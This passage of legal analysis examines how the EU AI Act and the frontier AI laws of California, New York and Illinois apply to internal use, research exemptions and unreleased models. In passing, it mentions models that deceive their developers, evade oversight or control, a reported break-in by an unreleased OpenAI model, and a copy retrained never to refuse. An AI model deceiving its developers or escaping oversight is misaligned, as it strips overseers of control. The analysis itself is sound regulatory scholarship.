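Signatories must update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to new tools. Kwon and Casper warn that the company itself decides which changes are material. A model could gain many small permissions over several months without any one of them prompting an update.

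### The dispute over internal use

The Act does not state whether it applies to a model that only the developer's staff use. Pistillo regards the question as open and examines four pathways, all beginning with systems, by which internal use could fall under the Act.

The most direct pathway for applying the Act to internal systems relies on the words "own use" in Article 3(11). If a company gives staff in its Dublin office access to an internal system, it supplies the system for its own use in the Union and so puts it into service. The definition of an AI system is not limited to products for outsiders. The argument is weakest on geography, because nobody has settled what counts as use "in the Union". A company that gave access only to staff in California would probably fall outside this provision.

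Pistillo also asks whether internal use could amount to placing a system on the market. The argument is that a "commercial activity" need not involve a sale. The Commission's general guide to product law describes such activity as supplying goods in a business context, and another EU regulation extends similar wording to goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and concedes that it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

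Pistillo finds support in the Commission's guidelines, which list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But the example covers only internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

The developer could also be covered as a deployer. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. The developer's Dublin office could therefore be the deployer of a tool that its American colleagues built. The wording supports this reading fairly well, but its effect would be limited because Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers. A company that was only a deployer would not have to document the model or assess its systemic risks.

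The remaining pathway is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers and deployers if people use a system's output in the EU. A company could run a research system in California and send the results to its Dublin staff, who use them. Slaughter and May explain that legislators included this rule partly to stop organisations from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing the output back. They also cite Commission guidance, written for the Act's transparency rules, that incidental or unforeseeable use of an output should not be enough to trigger duties. Sending results to colleagues is deliberate, so that guidance would not exclude it. But a court would have to apply a rule aimed partly at evasion to the ordinary sharing of research within a company.

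#### From systems to models

Even if one of these pathways succeeds, it brings only the system under the Act. The main duties for a powerful model apply only if the model is covered too. Opponents can point to Article 2(1)(a), where legislators provided for putting systems, but not models, into service. Pistillo's main answer is Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it states that when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

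Staff can do little with a model's weights alone, so the company builds the model into a system with an interface, tools and permissions. The argument is that the company puts this system into service for its own use when it gives EU staff access. Under Recital 97, it would then also have placed the model on the market, and Articles 53 and 55 would apply. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and expect it to cover most general-purpose models in operational internal use. The Commission's guidelines repeat the sentence from Recital 97 but do not apply it to a company whose only users are its own staff.

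Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones. Pistillo concedes that legislators might have accepted this, since some lawyers see the duties for models as a lighter version of those for systems.

The argument's weakest step is its dependence on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a broad research exemption based on a different recital, and opponents can use it against Recital 97. The best defence is that Recital 97 clarifies what "placing on the market" means and so does not contradict Article 2. That is plausible, but it gives the phrase a meaning few readers would expect.

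Recital 97 also provides that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a small model that sorts the company's meeting notes, but it might not cover one that writes much of the code for a paid service. The Act does not define "essential".

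The exception is less useful to the largest developers because the recital's next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because that sentence directly follows the exception, it looks like a limit on it. An opponent could reply that no obligation is "relevant" until the provider has placed the model on the market, but then "always" would add very little. The case for covering internal use is therefore stronger for the example model than for a small one.

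The company might instead claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and used solely for scientific research. It would have difficulty defending that claim for a general-purpose model it also intends to sell.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. The dispute has become more pressing since the July 2026 break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model. After that incident, Andrš (2026) warned in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume their in-house models are outside the Act.

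### The example model, stage by stage

If the company plans from the start to sell the example model in the EU and has signed the code, its duties develop as follows.

| Duty | In training | Staff use only | Sold through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Due within two weeks of forecasting that training will exceed 10^25 operations | Already done | Already done |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Expected from the start of the main run | Continues | Continues |
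| Report serious incidents | Expected under the code | Expected under the code | Required |
| Technical documentation; information for business customers | Record-keeping only | Disputed | Required |
| Public summary of training content | No | Disputed | Required |
| Model Report under the code | No | Disputed | Required |

During training, the Commission knows that the model exists and roughly how much computation it will use. It can ask how the company is managing the risks. The public may learn of the model from the Commission's list, but the company does not yet have to give the public any information.

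When staff begin using the model, the company has to decide whether it has placed the model on the market. On the narrow reading, it has not, and the documentation can wait until sales begin. Pistillo's reading makes the documentation and training summary due as soon as EU staff have access to a working system. The Model Report should then be due too, since the code ties it to market placement. Kwon and Casper accept that most internal models count as placed on the market but conclude that regulators will not receive Model Reports on them. Both can be true only if "placed on the market" has a narrower meaning in the code than in Recital 97.

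Once sales begin, all the duties apply, and they also affect the researchers' copy because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main pre-training run as one model. If the researchers retrain their copy never to refuse requests, the company must include the resulting risks in its continuous assessment, even though customers never use that copy.

If the company instead decides at the outset never to sell the model, then on the narrow reading it never becomes a provider and owes no notification, risk assessment or documentation. If it later sold a successor built with the model's help, the Act would apply only to the successor, which has its own pre-training run. On the broad reading, the company could avoid most of the duties by keeping both the system and its output out of the EU.

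### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had duties for the first year, but the Commission could not penalise them for breaches until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require the provider to reduce risks. The office can also fine the provider, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

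The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company slightly above the $500 million revenue assumed for the example would face a maximum of about €15 million, well below the probable cost of training the model. For the largest technology companies, 3% of turnover would be billions of euros.

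The AI Office plans to start with private technical discussions with providers, its "first tool of choice", rather than fines, and to use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough. Its capacity is limited. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

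Some of these powers are of little use against a model that only the company's staff use. A company cannot recall a model it never supplied to anyone. The AI Office could still ask for documents, test the model and order better safeguards, but the company could challenge each demand by arguing that the Act does not cover the model. The office would also need to know that the model exists. The notification duty is meant to ensure this, but a company that thinks its internal model is outside the Act has no reason to notify.

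## The EU AI Act's two research exemptions, applied to a university laboratory

A developer can also argue that the AI Act does not cover a model because it is research. The Act has two general research exemptions, which *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption. They matter most to universities, which often publish models but seldom sell them.

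The scientific-use exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. The development-phase exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

| | Scientific-use exemption, Article 2(6) | Development-phase exemption, Article 2(8) |
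|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | A model or system, and its output | Work on a model or system |
| Permitted purpose | Scientific research and development only | Any, including a future product |
| Use once finished | Exempt if it is only for scientific research | Not exempt |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Not mentioned | Not exempt |

A laboratory that builds a tool for analysing cancer images and uses it for years in its own studies can rely on the scientific-use exemption. A company developing a similar tool for sale can rely on the development-phase exemption until it supplies the tool to customers or starts using it.

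### What the development-phase exemption adds

The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) looks redundant. Most of the Act's duties begin when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, so earlier work seems to fall outside the Act anyway. Pistillo largely accepts this, and treats the exemption as consistent with the Act's general scope rather than as an exception to it.

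Article 2(8) still has some effect. Several duties for high-risk systems concern choices that developers make early, such as how they select training data. Without the provision, a regulator might argue that a laboratory was already in breach while still training a model. The provision also makes clear that real-world testing can bring a system under the Act before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It is less certain how much earlier work the provision protects. Pistillo thinks it could cover everything from planning experiments to the last stage of training, or only some of this.

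The scientific-use exemption still applies once a system is in use, so it is not redundant, but it is narrow. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, call it "precarious", citing the legal scholar Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). They add that researchers cannot easily foresee when their work will move from science into product development, especially if they have private partners.

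### A diagnostic model in five steps

Suppose a university group trains a model to find lung cancer in scans. It tests the model on stored scans, tries it on patients and posts it online with a paper. A hospital then adopts it.

The model performs one narrow task, so it is not a general-purpose model and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 do not apply. But a diagnostic system built on it would normally be high-risk, because it would be a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data, make the system accurate and secure, and document all this. According to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), these rules will not apply to regulated products until 2 August 2028. The example assumes they already apply.

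| Step | Does an exemption hold? | Deciding words | Who bears the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | "prior to" | Nobody |
| Offline testing | Yes | "testing" | Nobody |
| Trial on patients | No | "real world conditions" | The university |
| Posting online with a paper | Disputed | "commercial activity" | The university, if it has placed a system on the market |
| Adoption by a hospital | No | "put into service" | Whoever supplied the diagnostic system, which may be the hospital itself |

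#### In the laboratory

The development-phase exemption covers training and offline testing for both science and product development, so the group doesn't have to decide which it is doing during that work. It must still obey other EU law, including data protection rules on patients' scans.

A model's original purpose can affect whether it is exempt later. If the group set out to build a tool for patients, dropped the plan, and used the finished model only to study images, the model would not be exempt under a literal reading of Article 2(6), because the group did not develop it solely for research. Meszaros and colleagues find that result illogical and consider the model's status unclear. They are more confident that the scientific-use exemption does not cover a company's diagnostic tool that a university buys purely for research, because the company built the tool for another purpose.

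#### On patients

The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. For such a test, the group would need prior approval from the authorities and informed consent from patients, and would be subject to oversight and a time limit. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a six-month hospital trial.

It is harder to classify a "silent" trial, in which the group runs its system on live scans in the hospital but hides the results from doctors so that they can't affect treatment. Meszaros and colleagues argue that this may still be real-world testing, because the group is testing the system's ability to diagnose, which is its intended purpose. If the group were only checking the hardware or data transfer, the work might remain exempt. The boundary is uncertain because the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" but not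 "real-world conditions" itself.

Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways a developer might try to disguise a trial. It could feed small amounts of live data into a supposed simulation. It could split a diagnostic platform into three systems and declare only the one that prepares the images, while keeping the two diagnostic systems in the laboratory. Or a Belgian company could train a model on data collected in Belgium and hire an Indian company to test it on patients in India.

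They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the developer is. That argument is strong against the first two schemes but weaker against the Indian trial, because the patients and their doctors are outside the EU. A regulator would have to show that the Belgian company used the system's output in the EU when it received the results.

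The group might also claim the scientific-use exemption for its trial, since Article 2(6) does not mention real-world testing. The claim would be plausible if the group only wanted to learn how such models behave and had no plan for clinical use, but it would be hard to defend for a tool designed to diagnose patients.

#### Online, with a paper

Posting the model is the most disputed step, and also the most routine. Major AI conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to publish their models and code so that others can check and extend the work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that a researcher who posts a model may lose both exemptions.

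The development-phase exemption ends when a developer places a model or system on the market, even free of charge. The scientific-use exemption may not apply either, because Article 2(6) refers to putting a system into service, not placing it on the market. Pistillo also cites Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who doubt that a public release could have scientific research as its "sole purpose".

Wernick and Meding also question whether uploading a model is research. They quote a dictionary that defines research as "systematic investigation", which a group can complete without sharing its files. This argument is the weakest part of their case, because other scientists often need the model to check a paper's results, and Wernick and Meding accept that one could see publication as integral to research.

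The main counterargument is that a university posting a model with a paper is not placing it on the market, because that requires "commercial activity". The Commission's general guide to product law recommends judging this case by case, using factors such as how regularly someone supplies products, the products' characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can be engaged in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act lists public bodies among possible providers and excludes only personal, non-professional use of AI. They infer that professional activity can be commercial even when nothing is sold.

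The mention of public bodies does not show that their uploads are commercial, because a public body can become a provider by putting its own system into service, which requires no commercial activity. A single model posted with a paper looks much like an occasional supply. A laboratory that regularly releases diagnostic tools and maintains them for hospitals would find it harder to argue that its releases are non-commercial.

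Wernick and Meding also answer two broader objections. The first is that freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU. They reply that legislators protected it through specific exemptions, which do not mention publication. The second is that the Act is product safety law and research is not a product. They reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which a published model can affect.

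The group's duties may depend more on what it uploads than on why. The high-risk duties apply to systems, so Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers might avoid them by posting only a model's weights. If the group also puts a demonstration on its website, where visitors can submit a scan and receive a result, it is offering a system. An open-source licence would not exempt a high-risk system. This distinction between weights and systems is odd, because the group can switch off a website that proves dangerous but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

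If the duties apply, they are heavy for a university. The group would have to keep managing the system's risks after publication, even if the doctoral student who trained the model had left. Breaches of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million, and Wernick and Meding warn that regulators can fine public bodies as well as companies.

#### In the hospital

Once doctors use the system to diagnose patients, neither exemption applies. If the hospital downloaded the weights and built its own diagnostic tool around them, it has put a system into service for its own use and is the provider. If the university supplied a finished tool for diagnosis, the university is the provider and the hospital is a deployer, with separate duties under Article 26. In either case, AI Act certification would not be enough, because AI medical devices for clinical practice also need certification under EU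 medical device law, as *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains.

The university might have posted a working tool labelled "for research only". A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions and promotional material. If the hospital ignores the label and uses the tool for diagnosis, it may take over the provider's duties by changing that purpose. But a provider must also consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee, and the university could easily foresee doctors using a lung cancer detector for diagnosis.

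Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether adopting a research model means that somebody must check its compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Recital 25 suggests that the earlier research remains exempt, but that a system resulting from it must comply when it enters service. Even this could be difficult for the hospital, which would have to account for training data it did not collect, using records the Act never required the university to keep. A datasheet and a model card would help, if the research group had chosen to write them.

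### Proposed reforms

Wernick and Meding want legislators to amend the Act, or an authoritative body to interpret it, to confirm that researchers may publish their models and systems. In 2025 they proposed labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications", so that users would know the developers had not yet met the Act's requirements. Where researchers do have duties, Wernick and Meding would give research institutions the same concessions as small companies and start-ups. They would not let commercial developers use publication to escape the rules.

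Until then, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to post models rather than systems, state that the only purpose is scientific research, and rule out high-risk uses. They also recommend requiring anyone who downloads the model to agree that using it for something else changes its intended purpose. They concede that nobody knows how far such terms would protect a researcher. The advice is also a poor fit for general-purpose models, and it would not protect someone who released a model with obvious dangers.

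The proposed label would spare the university paperwork but wouldn't make the model safer for a hospital, so it would work best alongside a clear rule that whoever first puts the model to practical use takes on the provider's duties. The rule would also help the non-profit groups that Meszaros and colleagues worry about, which give away models for predicting disease or responding to disasters. If those groups faced the full duties, commercial suppliers might replace them.

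Meszaros and colleagues want the EU to define "scientific research" and "real-world conditions", and to set criteria for when a system has moved from research into use. They also suggest transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. Bizzaro and Napolitano call for detailed guidelines and safe harbours, meaning conditions under which researchers can be sure they are acting lawfully. They warn that the research exemptions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had similar aims but have seldom worked in practice.

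People outside academia also want guidance. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records stakeholders' requests to clarify both exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and product development. Non-binding guidelines would be quicker than an amendment but would leave more questions open.

### A company model for both science and products

Clearer rules for universities could create a loophole for companies. While the Act was still a draft, Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, raised the possibility of regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer exploits a gap in the rules to avoid duties. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that legislators had failed to recognise that research now involves many disciplines and both public and private bodies. A company could, for example, develop a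 tool with a university, label the work research, and commercialise the tool later.

Under Recital 25, the tool must comply once it becomes a product, so the research label would only delay the company's duties. Meszaros and colleagues also warn that enforcing the exemptions too strictly could push honest projects abroad. Some public funders require universities to have a company as a partner, and researchers often cannot tell at the outset whether their work will have commercial uses.

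A company could gain more from the research label if it never released the model, because it would then rely on the scientific-use exemption, which is not limited to universities. Meszaros and colleagues consider an organisation's public or private status a possible indication of whether this exemption applies, but it depends on whether the work is exclusively scientific.

Pistillo reads the exemption as requiring a developer to build a model or system specifically for scientific research and then use it for nothing else. The example model would fail both conditions, because its developer built it for a wide range of tasks and staff who use it to write a scientific paper may also use it to improve the paid service. Scientific research is therefore not its "sole purpose", even if the scientific work is genuine.

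AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is an example of mixed use. Its developers won a Nobel prize for it, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, also uses it. Even if Google DeepMind built AlphaFold purely for science, developing drugs is a different purpose. Whether a research exemption covers AlphaFold may matter little, because it is not a general-purpose model and the Act probably imposes few duties on it anyway.

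Recital 109 could support a more generous reading, because it says that people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research need not comply. This suggests that scientific use alone is enough. Pistillo rejects that reading because Article 2(6), which takes precedence, requires both scientific development and scientific use. Wernick and Meding are less sure that Article 2(6) applies to general-purpose models at all, since the Act seems to give those models separate research exemptions.

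The company might try to separate the two uses by building a special system for its scientists around the general-purpose model. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the special system might be exempt even though the model inside it is not.

#### What counts as scientific

The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo interprets this contrast using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two tests from this comparison, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

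Under both tests, a small model that safety researchers train to misbehave would count as scientific. So would a model that OpenAI trained with most of its weights set to zero to make its internal calculations easier to follow. Work on using computer chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current AI systems, would count as product-oriented.

The scale test is hard to defend outside chemistry. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, is enormous but plainly scientific. The GDPR, which Finck has compared with the AI Act, does not mention scale and calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work. That definition would cover much of what AI companies do, so a court that adopted it would have to rely heavily on the word "sole" to keep product development out of the exemption.

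The purpose test is more relevant, but it depends on a company's intentions, which can change. Suppose a company builds a separate model only to study new training methods. The research produces a better method, the company publishes it, and a year later engineers use it to train the next product. The work may have been purely scientific when the researchers did it. But if the company had expected to use the results from the start, the same work would look product-oriented, and a regulator would need internal plans and messages to tell the difference.

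## California, New York and Illinois: public reports at release, confidential reports on internal use

American state laws on the most powerful models set developers' duties without defining what counts as science. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no research exemption. A developer's duties depend on how much computation it used to train a model, its revenue and whether anyone outside the company can use the model. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53's text, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

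SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to adopt safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 dropped these requirements and tied its main public report to deployment.

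All three state laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition includes risks from developing, storing or using a model, so it can cover unreleased models. The laws do not cover a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants, which would be high-risk in the EU.

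### What counts as deployment

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The definition excludes access provided primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

A paid service clearly counts as deployment, even if the weights never leave the company's servers, because customers use the model. The law sets no minimum number of users, so a private contract with a single outside business is enough to require a public report.

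Posting the weights for download is also deployment, regardless of the developer's motives or the price, because anyone can then copy and modify them. A university that posts a model with a paper can argue in the EU that it is not engaged in commercial activity, but that argument would not help it in California.

A company that hires a security firm to spend two months attacking its model has not deployed the model, because the firm is evaluating it. That could change if the firm also used the model in its work for other clients. The company would then have to show that evaluation was still the primary purpose.

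An academic preview is the least certain case. Many previews would involve both evaluation, such as computer scientists testing how often the model makes mistakes, and ordinary use, such as biologists designing proteins with it. SB 53 also doesn't state whether the developer's purpose or the academics' purpose counts. A company could describe a trial with thousands of volunteers as an evaluation and postpone its public report, though this would be hard to defend if it never collected the results.

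Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes access for "researching" the model. The exclusion covers only research about the frontier model itself, so it would protect a preview for academics who study how the model works internally, but not one for biologists who use the model in their own research.

None of the laws specifies whether a developer's affiliate is a "third party", though they count affiliates' revenue when measuring the developer's size. A developer might therefore argue that it can share a model with a sister company without deploying it.

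### Duties at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. It need not include test results or describe the training data, so it is less informative than the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

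Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

### Duties that reach unreleased models

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, whether or not it has deployed anything. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it responds to incidents. Two of the topics concern unreleased models, namely how the developer protects their weights from theft or tampering and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

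Under SB 53, a developer must follow its own framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum standard for security or safeguards, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. The main pressure to promise more is publication, which lets critics compare developers' frameworks. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

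The law requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

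The state therefore receives some information about models that outsiders can't observe. Kwon and Casper object that it receives only summaries, without the underlying test results, and can't check them independently. A company must summarise "any assessment", but the law lets the company's framework determine which assessments take place, so a company that plans few will have little to report.

Some provisions of SB 53 discourage dishonest summaries. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who uses the model daily and notices something alarming, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

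Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which include certain injuries and deaths and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. This duty covers unreleased models, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

### How much internal use is "extensive"?

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how often staff use the model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its output.

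These measures of extensive use can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose 5,000 employees use one model to polish emails, while 20 researchers let another launch training runs overnight. A company that defined extensive use by headcount would review the email model and not the researchers' model, even though the researchers' model could do much more damage.

"Extensively" appears only in the requirement to describe reviews before a decision, although Kwon and Casper treat it as the threshold for regulating internal use in general. The requirements to provide confidential summaries and to describe how the company manages internal risks refer only to "internal use". A company therefore can't avoid the summaries by arguing that its staff use a model only lightly, but it can postpone the review until it decides that their use has become extensive. By then, staff may already depend on the model.

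The word "substantially" causes a similar problem for changes to a model. The company decides which changes matter, as it does with updates to the EU's Model Report, so a series of small changes may never require disclosure. The next quarterly summary might show their combined effect, but only if the company had done a new assessment.

No Californian agency has clear authority to settle what "extensively" means. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update some definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final version, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers each year but can only recommend changes to legislators. New York's regulator has broader rulemaking powers and could define extensive use there. Companies that operate in both states might then adopt New York's definition everywhere.

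### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with text close to SB 53. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the same law firm, argues that the three states' laws have effectively created a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three.

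The laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the statutes show the following differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
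| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
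| Exemption for universities | None | Accredited New York institutions, for academic AI research | None |

Registration matters most for unreleased models. Under New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. A company that trains a model in New York must therefore register even if it never intends to release the model. If it doesn't, the regulator can fine it $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company of that size. Illinois has a similar rule.

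The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. Kwon and Casper consider this a partial solution because the regulator knows which companies to ask but not which internal systems to ask about. New York's RAISE Act is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the company trained its model in Texas and gave access only to staff in California, the act would not apply.

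New York and Illinois give developers less time to report incidents than California does, and that time can start earlier. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company that spends a week confirming its suspicions would still be on time in California but could be late in New York.

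The three states' rules on internal use are nearly identical, and New York and Illinois, like California, leave "extensively" undefined. Regulators in New York and Illinois have somewhat more control over timing, because a company needs their agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for summaries. A Californian company could decide on its own that twice a year was reasonable, and the state would have to challenge that decision.

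Illinois delays its framework and annual independent audit requirements until 2028. The provisions on transparency reports, incidents and internal-use summaries have no delayed start date, so they appear to apply from January 2027. The framework delay will make little practical difference to large developers, since California already requires them to have a framework.

The rewritten RAISE Act still exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research. A New York university could train a frontier model to study it without registering or reporting. If it then sold access to businesses, the sales would probably not be exempt. Universities elsewhere cannot use the exemption, even if some of their work on a model takes place in New York.

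### The example model, stage by stage

The example model uses twice the training compute needed to count as a frontier model, and the company developing it exceeds the revenue threshold. If the company trains the model in 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force, the company's duties develop as follows.

| Duty | In training | Staff use only | Sold through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register in New York and Illinois | Required if any development takes place there | Required if the model operates there | Required if customers there can use it |
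| Publish and follow a framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required, at least after the run passes 10^26 operations | Required | Required |
| Send confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Unclear | Required | Required for continued staff use |
| Publish a transparency report | No | No | Required |

The company already counts as a large frontier developer during training, because SB 53 covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. It therefore needs a framework and must follow its own rules for protecting the weights. It doesn't have to tell California that the run has started, whereas in the EU a company that planned to sell the model would already have had to notify the Commission.

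Incidents are harder to classify at this stage. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the example model reaches that threshold only halfway through its run. If an interim version caused harm before then, the company could argue that it was not yet a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it. It is also unclear whether testing an interim version counts as "internal use" that belongs in a quarterly summary.

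When staff begin using the model for ordinary work, the summaries clearly apply. The company should also follow any review its framework requires for extensive use. The public can read the framework, but it describes the company's general approach and need not mention this model. California's law offers more certainty than the EU's because the company cannot argue that purely internal use falls outside it. If the EU's AI Act applies, however, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test the model, while SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to do either.

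Once the company sells access, it must publish the transparency report. The report covers the deployed model, so it need not describe a copy that researchers have retrained never to refuse requests. Any assessment of that copy's risks would go into the confidential summaries. The Model Report under the EU's code of practice should cover both versions, so a regulator can more easily see how they differ.

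If the company never sells the model, the framework is the only document it must publish. It could use the model for years while giving regular risk reports only to a few state officials.

### A smaller company or a university

Suppose a start-up with $1 billion from investors but only $20 million in annual revenue trains the same model. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to register, publish a framework or send summaries of internal-use risk. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish the basic transparency report when it deploys the model.

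Even these duties are hard to enforce, because all three states let the attorney general seek civil penalties for missing reports only from large frontier developers. In California, an employee could sue the start-up for retaliation, but the state could not penalize it under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

Legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, and SB 53 acknowledges that such companies may need further regulation later. But a start-up that can pay more than $100 million for a training run can probably afford to write a quarterly summary. The revenue test works especially poorly for unreleased models, because a company that keeps its best models to itself has less to sell. The start-up could stay below $500 million in revenue for years while running a very capable model internally. It would become a large developer in the calendar year after its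 revenue passed the threshold.

Most universities are exempt in practice because they can't afford to train a frontier model. The university that built a lung cancer detector would have no duties under these laws, because its model isn't general-purpose and is far too small. A university that adapts another developer's frontier model is probably also exempt from SB 53, which defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

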